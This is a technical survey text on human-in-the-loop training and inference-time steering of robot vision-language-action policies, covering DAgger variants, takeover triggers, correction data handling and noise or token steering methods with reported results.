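People are bad at the expert's job in DAgger. In the simplest form of DAgger, the person says what they would do while the policy controls the robot, so they never feel the effect of their actions. In another version, the software randomly picks either the person's action or the policy's at each step, which the person feels as a delay in the controls.

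In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) instead let the person decide when to take over. The operator watches, takes over when the policy enters an unsafe situation, steers the robot back to safety without interruption, and then returns control. Only the steps under human control go into the dataset.

The HG-DAgger paper tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 human-labelled steps and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the policy took more of the control. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the copying policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger left the road once and had one collision, while HG-DAgger did neither.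 The paper warns that too little data was collected on the car for firm conclusions.

HG-DAgger became the usual starting point for work on robot arms, but it doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. If the operator doesn't notice a mistake, the right action for it is never added to the dataset. The operator must also watch constantly and react fast, and Kelly and colleagues advise against the method where people can't do this. With practice, an operator may be able to step in before anything visibly goes wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) calls such takeovers proactive and those that follow an error reactive.

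Kelly and colleagues also recorded how uncertain the policy was each time the driver took over. They measured uncertainty by training several copies of the policy and checking how much their outputs disagreed, then used the average disagreement at the most recent takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, collisions were 12 times rarer when the car started in situations below this threshold. A computer could therefore make some of the operator's decisions about when to step in.

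### Letting software call for a takeover

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, built a trigger from two tests. The novelty test also measures disagreement between several copies of the policy, which tends to be high in situations unlike the training data. The risk test covers familiar situations where the robot often fails anyway, such as threading a ring onto a peg. It uses a critic $\hat{Q}$ that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the goal, with a discount for taking longer:

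$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a).$$

The software calls the operator if either score exceeds its threshold. The user sets both thresholds by choosing a budget. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the score that only 1% of previously visited situations exceeded. The policy gets control back only when its actions closely match the operator's current actions and its risk falls below the median. This stricter condition keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

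In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it onto a peg. All methods began with 30 demonstrations. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods that call the operator when they predict a large disagreement between the operator and the policy.

| Method | Who triggers | Takeovers per successful episode | Human actions per successful episode | Later success without help |
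|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | – | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | Software | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Software | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Software | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest takeovers, but they were long, so it used more than twice as many human actions per successful episode as HG-DAgger. Some of its higher success rate may come from the extra data. Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as the number of takeovers times the sum of the switching delay and the length of a takeover. By that formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the operator less than HG-DAgger only if each switch takes more than about 38 time steps. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching the robot, which software triggers are meant to reduce.

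A second experiment did account for attention. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. When software triggered the takeovers, they also played a card-matching game while no robot needed help. Under HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and did not play the game. ThriftyDAgger averaged 7.9 takeovers and 9.2 completed insertions per session, compared with 10.6 and 5.1 for HG-DAgger. In a test on a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger averaged 1.42 takeovers per successful episode and HG-DAgger 1.55. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger then succeeded 12 times out of 15 and the one trained with HG-DAgger 10 times, a difference too small to show which was better.

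These tests are awkward to use with a large model. Training several copies of a VLA takes a lot of compute, and the thresholds depend on one version of the policy, so engineers have to reset them after every round.

### A trigger based on progress

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids both problems by monitoring the task instead of the policy. It sends the camera images and the instruction to Robometer, the reward model described earlier, and applies two rules to Robometer's progress estimates, which run from 0 to 1.

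The drop rule looks at the last 75 steps, or 3.75 seconds in simulation. It calculates the Spearman correlation between progress and time, which is +1 if progress rose at every step and −1 if it fell at every step. The rule calls the operator if the correlation is below −0.9 and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest point in the window. The size condition is there because a tiny but steady decline can also have a correlation near −1. The stall rule looks at the last 225 steps and calls the operator if the correlation is below zero, which means that progress has had no upward trend for about 11 seconds. In symbols, with $\rho$ for the correlation and $\Delta$ for the drop, the software calls for a takeover when

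$$(\rho_{75} < -0.9 \;\text{ and }\; \Delta \ge 0.05) \quad\text{or}\quad \rho_{225} < 0.$$

A slipping cup should set off the drop rule, and a gripper that keeps missing the cup should set off the stall rule.

On four simulated tasks, the method reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96% with the best settings for each task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off the trigger and the share of successes that don't. Settings tuned on one task often transferred poorly to others. Settings tuned on three tasks worked as well on a fourth, on average, as settings tuned for that task, although the trigger came about 7% later. Li and colleagues then used the same settings, given above, for all their training experiments.

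The real-robot experiments used π0.5 on four tasks: stacking blocks, putting a marker in a cup, moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, and emptying a basket. Once called, the operator controlled the robot for the rest of the episode. Each of the two training rounds used 1,500 steps of human control, or only 100 seconds per task.

Li and colleagues report a combined score for success and human effort and do not count the takeovers. But because each task has only 20 rollouts, nearly every score matches only one pair of whole numbers. The table shows the total results after the second round, assuming the team used the same 20 rollouts for both measures. Diff-DAgger calls the operator when a diffusion or flow policy has a high training loss on its own proposed action.

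| Trigger | Succeeded without help (of 80) | Rollouts with a call for help | Successes if an operator had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-DAgger | 51 | 39 | 78 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 42 | 62 | 72 |
| Diff-DAgger | 44 | 26 or 31 | 62 or 65 |

The policy succeeded in 39 of 80 rollouts before any corrections, and Reward-DAgger improved on that the most, though its lead over the other two triggers could be luck. The triggers differed more clearly in when they called for help. ThriftyDAgger called in at least 26 of the 42 rollouts that the policy went on to complete by itself. Reward-DAgger did so in at least 10 of 51, a lower rate but a higher one than Li and colleagues suggest. Diff-DAgger called least often and missed many failures.

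The trigger responds only after trouble has begun. The robot can repeat failed grasps for several seconds before the stall rule applies, and Li and colleagues say this limits the method where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

### Taking the controls and handing them back

Taking over can spoil the data if the operator's hand controller is in a different pose from the robot's arm, because the robot jumps to match it and the recording starts with a movement unrelated to the task. The problem is worst for robot hands with many joints. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses two hands with 20 joints each. At a takeover, its system moves the robot back to a pose recorded shortly before the failure, displays the operator's hand and the robot's so that the operator can match them, and then shifts gradually from the old command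 to the operator's over two seconds. Ordinary grippers can be handled more simply. The robot follows changes in the controller's position from the moment the operator presses a button, so the two poses never have to match.

Methods also differ in what happens after the operator takes over. HG-DAgger returns control once the robot is safe, so one rollout can contain several takeovers. This makes full use of each rollout, but the policy then continues from a situation it might never have reached alone. In Reward-DAgger, the operator finishes the task, which gives more data on the later steps but takes more of the operator's time. RaC, described next, ends the episode after one takeover.

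### RaC: back to a familiar state before correcting

An operator who takes over after a missed grasp usually does the quickest thing, which is to complete the grasp from wherever the gripper happens to be. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, argue that this teaches the policy a difficult skill in an unusual situation. They give operators at Carnegie Mellon University two rules:

- First move the robot back to a situation that is common in the demonstrations, then complete the current step of the task. Hu and colleagues call these two parts recovery and correction.
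- End the episode as soon as the step is complete. Otherwise the later steps would start from situations that the policy and the person produced together, and the policy may never reach them alone.

For example, if the hanger misses the shirt's collar, the operator backs the hanger out to where an insertion normally begins and then inserts it. To help operators find a familiar position, the software overlays the camera image with a heatmap of the grippers' positions during the demonstrations.

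In Kelly and colleagues' driving experiments, the operator was also supposed to return the car to a safe state. This usually advances the task too, because the car keeps moving forward as it steers back into its lane. In manipulation, a recovery often undoes progress, so operators tend to skip it unless told not to. In simulation, ordinary takeovers contained three to ten times as much correction as recovery, while RaC kept the ratio between one and two. Demonstrations contain even less recovery. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large public dataset, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.7% of episodes.

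The reasoning behind RaC is that backing up is easier to learn than the step itself. Many positions are good enough to start again from, whereas only a few count as success. Suppose that the policy completes a step with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that after a failed attempt it returns to a good starting position with probability $q$. If it can retry without limit and the attempts are independent, its overall chance of success $S$ satisfies

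$$S = p + (1-p)\,q\,S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,q}.$$

With $p=0.6$ and $q=0.9$, $S$ is 0.94. A task with five such steps would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 8% without retries, even though the policy is no better at any single attempt.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three real tasks for a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt (five steps), sealing an airtight lid (five steps) and packing a burger in a takeaway box (seven steps). They also tested it on a simulated assembly task. They used a flow policy with 368 million weights that predicts one second of movement at a time. For each task, they collected full demonstrations, trained the policy, and then repeated the loop for six rounds with the shirt, ten with the lid and nine with the box. The retraining data contained the demonstrations, all the human-controlled steps, and any rollouts that the policy completed without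 help.

With five hours of training data, not counting the time operators spent watching the robot, the policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with 75% for Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed, which used an estimated 89 hours of demonstrations, and about 64% for ByteDance's GR-3, which used 116 hours. They base their claim of a tenfold saving in data on this comparison. It is a rough one, because the three teams used different robots and GR-3 also had to turn its base to reach the rack. Hu and colleagues also estimated ALOHA's hours by assuming one minute per demonstration and read GR-3's success rate off a diagram. On their own robot, where the comparison is fair, RaC needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations to reach the same performance on the shirt. It also outperformed HG-DAgger, which outperformed full demonstrations.

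The scaling result is that, from one round to the next, the success rate rose roughly linearly with the average number of recoveries in successful rollouts. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that answer better when they reason for longer. The trend fits the argument about retries but doesn't prove it, because policies from later rounds had also trained on more data of every kind. Retrying also takes time, and in simulation RaC's successful rollouts were longer than those of the other methods. A separate simulation test found that ending the episode after the takeover led to faster improvement than letting the policy continue, which supports the second rule.

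RaC's policy was not a large pretrained model, and Hu and colleagues leave VLAs to future work. I expect the first rule to carry over, because a VLA trained mostly on clean demonstrations also has few recoveries in its training data. The rule can't help when a mistake is irreversible, such as breaking an egg.

 

### Chunks that begin before a takeover

A policy that outputs action chunks needs whole chunks as training examples, but operators rarely take over at the beginning of one. If a chunk has 30 steps and the operator takes over after step 12, the recording contains 12 steps of the policy's mistake followed by 18 steps of the operator's correction. A policy trained to copy this chunk learns to make the mistake before correcting it.

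The safest solution is to train only on chunks that are human-controlled from start to finish. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used HG-DAgger to prepare a shared policy for many robots, the team marked each step with $m_t=1$ if a person supplied the action and $m_t=0$ otherwise. A chunk of $H$ steps starting at $t$ qualified only if

$$m_t\, m_{t+1} \cdots m_{t+H-1} = 1.$$

The team also discarded the first few starting points after each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls. At 30 steps per second, a three-second takeover has 90 steps and yields 61 complete chunks of 30 steps. Dropping the first ten starting points leaves 51. A takeover that lasts less than a second is too short to yield even one chunk. In *DreamVLA* (2026), which uses a simulated expert, chunks also never cross the boundary of a recovery.

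Reinforcement learning can use the mixed chunk. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), the operator's actions overwrite the matching steps of the chunk and the other steps stay unchanged. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) describes a similar replacement. This is reasonable because a critic has to learn how well a sequence of actions turned out, and the mixed chunk accurately records what the robot did. Plain copying has no critic, so it can't separate the good steps from the bad.

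Papers differ on whether to train on the part of the rollout before the takeover. According to *RePO-VLA* (2026), the lead-up to a failure should not count as expert data, and one version of its DAgger baseline keeps only the corrective part, as a separate episode. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) kept entire rollouts and found that a mixture of whole episodes and takeovers worked better than either alone. These findings are compatible because most of a rollout before a takeover is usually competent, and only the last few seconds show the mistake. A sensible compromise is to keep the earlier part at a low weight and cut the seconds just before the takeover.

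### Mixing the data and retraining

Original DAgger pools all the data, but a few minutes of corrections can have little effect when mixed with hours of demonstrations. Engineers therefore fix the share of each training batch that comes from each source. In simulation, Li and colleagues drew 30% of each batch from demonstrations and 70% from corrections. For one task they had 9,293 demonstration steps and 3,000 correction steps after the first round, so the network was trained on each correction step about seven times as often as each demonstration step.

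*Scalable Behavior Cloning* took a more cautious approach with a box-folding policy that had reached only 24% after ordinary finetuning. Each round added 1 to 1.5 hours of rollouts. The training mixture was 80% data from the previous round, 10% new takeovers and 10% the rest of the new rollouts. People controlled the robot for about 30% of the first round's steps, so each of those steps counted about 2.3 times as much as a step under the policy's control. As takeovers become rarer in later rounds, the fixed 10% share gives each one more weight, so a careless correction does more damage.

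Neither ratio is a general rule. A policy that fails in one narrow situation can probably be trained with a small share of corrections, while one that fails everywhere needs a larger share.

Engineers must also choose which weights each round starts from. The box-folding team continued from the previous round's model for 75,000 training steps. This takes less training than starting over, but any damage from earlier rounds carries forward. Restarting from the pretrained weights and training on all the data avoids that, but it repeats earlier training. Direct comparisons of the two approaches for large policies are hard to find. On the real robots, Li and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. This limits how much of the model can change and makes it easy to remove an unsuccessful update.

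Robots can also learn from corrections through reinforcement learning instead of copying them. *ALOE* (2026), by Yang, Wang and colleagues, used reinforcement learning on data that included takeovers and beat a DAgger baseline on four real tasks.

### How lost skills show themselves

The number of takeovers may fall even when finetuning on narrow corrections erases other skills, because the operator sees only the task being trained. Engineers should especially check whether the robot starts to fail from positions that used to be easy, makes recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong, or carries out the corrected task when told to do a different one.

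Such a loss is hard to detect with few trials, as the experiments with Reward-DAgger show. On the block-stacking task, the success rate of the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger's takeovers fell from 70% to 55% between the first and second rounds. That is a drop from 14 successes to 11 in 20 rollouts, and a policy with a true success rate of 70% would score 11 or lower about one time in nine. To tell a lost skill from bad luck, engineers need to repeat a fixed set of old tasks and starting positions after every round and keep the previous weights for comparison.

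### What goes wrong, and the sign of each fault

| Fault | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The operator steps in too late | Takeovers keep happening at the same moment, round after round | Step in earlier, or move the robot back before correcting |
| The controls jump at the handover | The robot jerks when the operator takes over, and later jerks by itself in similar situations | Align the poses and drop the first steps |
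| The policy copies its own mistakes | The same failure becomes more common after retraining | Remove mixed chunks and the seconds before each takeover |
| Takeovers contain no recoveries | The robot pushes on from a bad position and never backs up | Use RaC's first rule |
| Corrections outweigh the demonstrations | Success falls from ordinary starting positions | Lower their share, or restart from earlier weights |
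| The trigger is too sensitive | The software interrupts rollouts that would have succeeded | Raise the thresholds, using rollouts from several tasks |
| The trigger is not sensitive enough | Rollouts fail without a call for help | Lower the thresholds, or have a person watch |

A drop in takeovers is weak evidence that the robot is improving, because operators also step in less often when they are tired or more tolerant of mistakes. The robot's success rate without human intervention is a better measure.

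## Steering a robot model without changing its weights

Engineers can also use human feedback to steer a robot, which means changing what it does while the weights of its policy stay fixed. Steering avoids the cost of retraining a large model, and engineers can switch it off at any time. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) states the assumption behind most steering methods: the pretrained policy can already produce suitable actions but often fails to pick them.

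For a given instruction and set of images, the chunk of actions that a flow policy outputs depends only on its starting noise. Engineers can therefore choose the noise, alter the steps that turn it into a chunk, or generate several complete chunks and pick one. Other policies output actions as a string of symbols, and a user can insert their own symbols. Engineers can also turn a correction into a small program that helps choose the robot's actions in similar situations.

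### Sampling several chunks and picking one

The simplest method makes use of the policy's randomness:

1. The policy turns several noise samples into several chunks.
2. A scoring model rates each chunk, or a person indicates which one they want.
3. The robot carries out the best chunk, and the process repeats with new images.

If each sample is suitable with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ samples is suitable is

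$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Five samples raise the chance of finding a suitable chunk from 30% to 83% when $p=0.3$, but only from 1% to 5% when $p=0.01$. These figures assume that the scorer always recognises a suitable chunk.

V-GPS (Nakamoto et al., 2024) scores actions with a value function, which learns from recorded robot data how promising an action is for a given instruction. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) uses a path drawn on the camera image instead of a value function. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model names the object that matters, a detector finds it, and the vision-language model lists the points in the image that the gripper should pass through. The policy then samples five action chunks at a time. Software projects the gripper positions from each chunk onto the image and picks the chunk that stays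 closest to the path. This step takes less than a millisecond because the vision-language model runs only at the start of the task.

The method raised success by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots (apparently percentage points), and it outperformed V-GPS in both settings. The benefit levelled off at about eight samples, while the computation required kept rising in proportion to the number of samples. Because the path never changes, the method may fail if something moves the object during the task.

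A person can instead steer a policy by sketching a path. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), users sketched a route through a simulated maze. A diffusion policy generated 32 routes, and the software kept the one closest to the sketch. This cut the distance to the sketch from 0.27 to 0.16 without adding collisions. The same procedure did not help with a policy whose 32 routes were nearly identical.

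Images can't show everything that matters, such as how hard a gripper is squeezing a pipette. In *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2026) therefore used a learned model to predict what the cameras and touch sensors would register after each sampled sequence of actions. They then steered the policy in two stages. In the first, Robometer, the reward model described earlier, scores the predicted images, and the software picks the best sequence. In the second, the software adds some noise back to the start of that sequence and has the policy denoise the sequence again, while nudging it towards touch readings that match a description such as "grasp lightly". The paper reports a 51% improvement in overall success over the base policy on three real tasks.

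### Pushing each sampling step along a gradient

Picking from finished chunks fails if none of them is suitable. Gradient guidance instead influences a chunk while the policy is still generating it. It needs a differentiable score. At every sampling step, the software uses the score's gradient to shift the numbers in the chunk slightly in the direction that improves the score fastest.

Wang and colleagues borrowed this technique from image generation so that people could direct a robot with a click or a sketch. Let $\xi(A, z)$ be the distance between the path of chunk $A$ and the user's input $z$. Leaving out the fresh noise that some samplers add, the diffusion step becomes

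$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\Big(A^{k} - \gamma\big[\epsilon_\theta(o, A^{k}, k) + \beta\,\nabla \xi(A^{k}, z)\big]\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. With $\beta=0$, this is the ordinary diffusion step.

A strong push can produce a chunk that matches the user's input but doesn't work as a movement. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating each step several times at the same noise level before moving to the next, which gives the policy more chances to pull the chunk back towards familiar movements. They call this stochastic sampling. They tested it in a toy kitchen, where users clicked on the object they wanted the robot to handle:

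| Method | Did what the user wanted | Carried out the action successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Plain gradient guidance, weak push | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| User moves the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

The more closely the robot followed the user, the more often it failed to carry out the action. Moving the arm by hand gave the user the most control but left the robot in positions from which the policy often couldn't continue.

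The timing of the guidance also matters. In a simulated block-stacking task, guidance at every denoising step led the robot to the right block in 86% of trials, but only 15% of trials ended in a successful pick or placement. When guidance stopped halfway through denoising, the robot still chose the right block in 83% of trials, and 84% ended successfully. The early steps seem to determine where the arm goes, and the later ones to restore the details of a workable movement.

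The score can also come from sources other than a click. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) uses images of wanted and unwanted outcomes. A separate model predicts the result of a chunk, and the gradient moves the chunk towards the wanted outcomes and away from the others. In simulation, the robot performed the desired behaviour 70% of the time on average, about nine times as often as without guidance. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write the scoring function as code for each stage of a task. The paper reports gains of up to 31 percentage points on one simulated benchmark and 13 on another.

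### PreferenceFlow: learning the score from takeovers

In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a score that, unlike those above, learns from an operator's corrections. They tested it on a robot arm that had to insert an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger. Errors too small to matter in most tasks can prevent insertion.

For each task, the team finetuned all the weights of π0.5 on 50 demonstrations and froze them. Operators then supervised 50 episodes and took over when needed, making corrections for about two to five seconds per episode, or roughly two to four minutes per task.

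The software cut the person's actions during each takeover into overlapping windows of ten steps, or a third of a second. It paired each window with the first ten steps of the chunk that the frozen policy generated from the same starting state. The team labelled the human chunk in each pair as better and trained a preference model $F(o, A)$ on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

A model that ranks chunks correctly can still have gradients that are useless for steering. They may be so large that they throw the arm off course, or they may keep pushing when nothing is wrong. The team added two penalties to prevent this. The gradient cap applies to both chunks in each pair and penalises only gradients longer than a limit $g_{\max}$:

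$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \|\nabla_A F(o,A)\| - g_{\max}\big)^2\Big].$$

If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 0.8 costs nothing and one of length 3 costs 4. The zero-gradient penalty applies to the original demonstrations. It adds a little noise $\varepsilon$ to each demonstrated chunk $A^E$ and penalises any gradient there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\nabla_A F(o, A^{E} + \varepsilon)\|^2\Big].$$

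As a result, the preference model should have little influence when the robot is already moving as a demonstrator would.

While the robot runs, each sampling step has two parts. The preference model learned from finished chunks, so the software first estimates where the current noisy chunk is heading:

$$\hat{A} = A^{s} + (1-s)\,v_\theta(o, A^{s}, s).$$

It then calculates the gradient at that estimate and adds it to the policy's direction, with a weight $\lambda$:

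$$A^{s+1/K} = A^{s} + \frac{1}{K}\Big(v_\theta(o, A^{s}, s) + \lambda\,\nabla F(o, \hat{A})\Big).$$

Take a single number in the chunk. Suppose it is 0.2 at $s=0.5$, the policy's velocity is 0.6, the step size is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 1. The estimated final value is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. If the preference gradient there is −0.4, the next value is

$$0.2 + 0.1 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.22,$$

compared with 0.26 without guidance. If the velocity and gradient stayed the same for the remaining steps, the number would finish at 0.3 instead of 0.5.

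The team ran 50 trials per task for each method. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Ethernet | USB | SATA | Charger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen π0.5 | 66 | 70 | 68 | 72 | 69 |
| QGF, guided by a critic | 74 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| FlowDAgger | 78 | 80 | 76 | 80 | 78.5 |
| Finetuning on the corrections | 82 | 84 | 88 | 84 | 84.5 |
| PreferenceFlow | 90 | 92 | 92 | 88 | 90.5 |

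PreferenceFlow succeeded in 181 of 200 trials, compared with 138 for the frozen policy. It had 12 more successes than finetuning on the same corrections, a difference that could be due to chance. QGF uses the same sampling formula but replaces the preference model with a critic. That critic learned only from whole attempts labelled as successes or failures, so the result fits the earlier point that outcome labels give little information about where a mistake occurred.

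The team also tested whether the improvement came from the content of the corrections. They randomly reversed labels in the pairs, so the model often treated the robot's chunk as the better one. The success rate fell to 63.5%, below the frozen policy's, so guidance alone doesn't help, and wrong labels can make the policy worse.

Both penalties were essential at the original guidance weight. Removing the gradient cap cut the success rate to 15%, and removing the zero-gradient penalty cut it to 5%. With both removed, the robot was too unstable to test. The team then lowered the weight for each version until the robot ran stably. The success rate was then 81% without the cap, 74.5% without the zero-gradient penalty, and 69% with neither, the same as with no steering.

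Ten episodes with takeovers were enough to reach 78.5%. Each further set of ten added less, and the last added only 1.5 percentage points.

One test of PreferenceFlow used ranking instead of gradients. The policy sampled five action chunks, and the robot carried out the one with the highest preference score. This succeeded in 92% of trials, at least as good a result as with gradients, so the useful part of PreferenceFlow seems to be the score it learns from takeovers. Ranking is probably the better method to try first when the system can draw five samples per decision, since it doesn't depend on well-behaved gradients.

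The method assumes that the operator's movement is always better than the policy's, which is false when a correction is hesitant or careless. The comparison also slightly favors the operator, who can react to what happens during the window, whereas the policy's chunk depends only on the images at the start. Tang and colleagues warn that longer windows may make the comparisons noisier. They tested only insertion tasks on one arm.

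### Choosing the starting noise

Engineers can train a small network to choose the noise from which sampling starts, instead of adjusting the sampling steps. The large policy still produces the movement, so the result should resemble something it has learned.

DSRL, which Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains this network by reinforcement learning. *SteerAct* (2026) describes DSRL as treating the frozen policy as a fixed transformation from noise to action. The robot tries different noise, receives a reward when the task succeeds, and gradually favours the noise that leads to success. A person only has to label the outcomes, but the robot has to find good behaviour by trial and error.

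An operator's correction could save much of that search, except that it consists of actions and the network needs noise. Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, solved this by running the flow policy backwards. Their loop has four steps:

1. An operator takes over and supplies a corrective chunk.
2. The software works out which starting noise would have made the frozen policy output that chunk.
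3. A small noise network learns to output this noise when it receives the same observation.
4. The robot runs again, with the noise network replacing the random draw, and the operator corrects it where needed.

The second step is harder than it looks. Undoing one sampling step means solving

$$A^{s} = A^{s+1/K} - \frac{1}{K}\,v_\theta(o, A^{s}, s),$$

where the unknown $A^s$ appears on both sides. The software starts by guessing that $A^s$ equals $A^{s+1/K}$, calculates the right-hand side, and puts the answer back in as a better guess. Suppose the velocity is always −2 times the current value and the step size is 0.1, so a forward step takes 1 to 0.8. Going backwards, the first calculation gives $0.8 + 0.1 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$. The next gives 0.992 and the one after that 0.998, approaching the correct value of 1.

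Murray and colleagues repeat the calculation five times for each of the ten steps, which takes about half a second per chunk. In a simulated assembly task, a noise network trained with one calculation per step succeeded 59% of the time, below the base policy's 64%. A network trained with five calculations per step succeeded 87% of the time.

Half of each training batch comes from successful rollouts, along with the noise that produced them, because training only on corrections would make the noise network fit a few unusual moments. The whole procedure needs about 8 GB of graphics memory, no more than running π0.5 itself.

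On 12 simulated tasks with 50 additional rollouts or demonstrations per method, FlowDAgger raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 53% to 78%. Full finetuning reached 71% and DSRL 55%, but DSRL was at a disadvantage because it learns by trial and error, and 50 attempts are few for that. On eight real tasks with five to twenty episodes of corrections each, FlowDAgger raised the average from 48% to 77%, while full finetuning reached 65%. The largest gain was in packing a toolbox, from 13% to 80%. FlowDAgger did better than full finetuning on six tasks, tied on pressing a button and did slightly worse at stacking Jenga blocks.

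In Tang and colleagues' insertion tests, however, FlowDAgger performed worse than finetuning on the corrections. The version they used needs corrections of a full 50 steps, or 1.7 seconds, and many of their takeovers were probably shorter. PreferenceFlow can use corrections of a third of a second. Which method suits a task may therefore depend on how long takeovers typically last.

*UniSteer* (2026) also converts human corrections into target noise, but then continues to improve the noise network by reinforcement learning. The corrections give the robot a good starting point for its search, and the reward lets it improve beyond what the operator demonstrated. Operators performed an average of only 0.98 complete trajectories per training round and took over partway through a few others. On four real tasks, the policy adapted better than with DSRL-style learning alone or direct copying of the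 corrections.

The noise can also carry a rough instruction for a single moment. *RoboPrompt* (2026) turns sparse human input into a draft action, which the base policy then refines from a partly noisy state. The starting noise level is adjustable, and more noise lets the policy move further from what the person asked for.

Another option is to search for suitable noise while the robot runs. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) does this to avoid obstacles absent from the training data. It uses policies that turn noise into a chunk in a single step, which makes the search fast enough for live control. The search has to avoid noise unlike the noise used in training, because the policy has not learned how to handle it. A random noise vector of $d$ numbers nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, or about 18 for a chunk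 of 320 numbers, so the method penalises noise that is much longer or shorter.

### Inserting a user's tokens

Some VLAs output actions as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with each token depending on the ones before it, so they have no starting noise to choose. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) steers such a model by supplying the first few tokens.

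Their model, π0-FAST, describes each joint's movement as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. For a chunk of $H$ steps, the strength of wave $k$ is

$$\hat{A}_{k} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} A_t \cos\left(\frac{\pi}{H}\left(t+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right).$$

When $k=0$, the cosine is always 1, so $\hat{A}_0$ is the sum of the joint's movements. Coefficients with higher $k$ describe finer changes. The model outputs the coefficients for the slow waves (low $k$) first, so its early tokens determine the general direction and its later ones add detail.

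A user presses a key for left, right, forward, back, up or down. The software converts the key press into a constant velocity for each joint, then converts those velocities into tokens. It places the first few tokens at the start of the model's output, and the model generates the rest from the images, the instruction and those first tokens. A few early tokens can express a constant velocity because it contains only the lowest-frequency component.

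The robot went to the block that the user intended in 38% of trials with one inserted token and in every trial with two. Inserting more tokens made its path less direct, and with six it sometimes missed the intended block. When two tokens were inserted at a later point in the sequence, the robot still usually picked up a block, but it was less often the intended one.

Seven people then used the keys to help with two household tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Their help raised the success rate from 10% to 72.5% and cut the median time from 74 to 42 seconds. In the second, the robot had to swap two sponges using a spare plate, which takes three moves. The model has no memory of earlier moves, and it never completed the swap alone. With help, the robot completed 93.8% of the required moves, compared with 16.7% without.

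Users supplied the memory and sense of direction, while the model handled the grasping. Chan and Kao suggest that this could help people with limited movement, including those who control a computer through a brain implant. They did not test users driving the arm directly with the same six keys, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on the model. The robot also learns nothing from the key presses, so the user has to help again next time.

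### Turning a correction into a reusable rule

The reason for a correction usually applies beyond the exact position in which the operator gave it. For example, someone who straightens a tilting mug above a plate wants the robot to keep mugs upright whenever it puts them down. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to extract this reason from the operator's takeover and a short spoken or written explanation.

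After a takeover, the system works as follows:

1. The vision-language model identifies the objects, parts or places that the explanation refers to. Other software locates them in three dimensions and tracks them through the recording.
2. The vision-language model writes a small program that calculates a cost from their positions.
3. The system checks the program against the recording. The cost must be higher, on average, just before the takeover than during the correction. If it isn't, the vision-language model revises the program.
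4. When the robot runs again, the system finds the same kinds of objects in the new scene and monitors the cost. If the cost passes a threshold, the policy samples several chunks, a motion model predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The program has three parts:

$$C = G\,\big(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}}\big).$$

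The gate $G$ is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. In the mug example, $G$ could be 1 only when the mug is near the plate, and $C_{\text{correction}}$ could be the angle of tilt. A tilted mug on the other side of the room would then add no penalty. The last term keeps the robot working on the task, so that it doesn't satisfy the correction by standing still.

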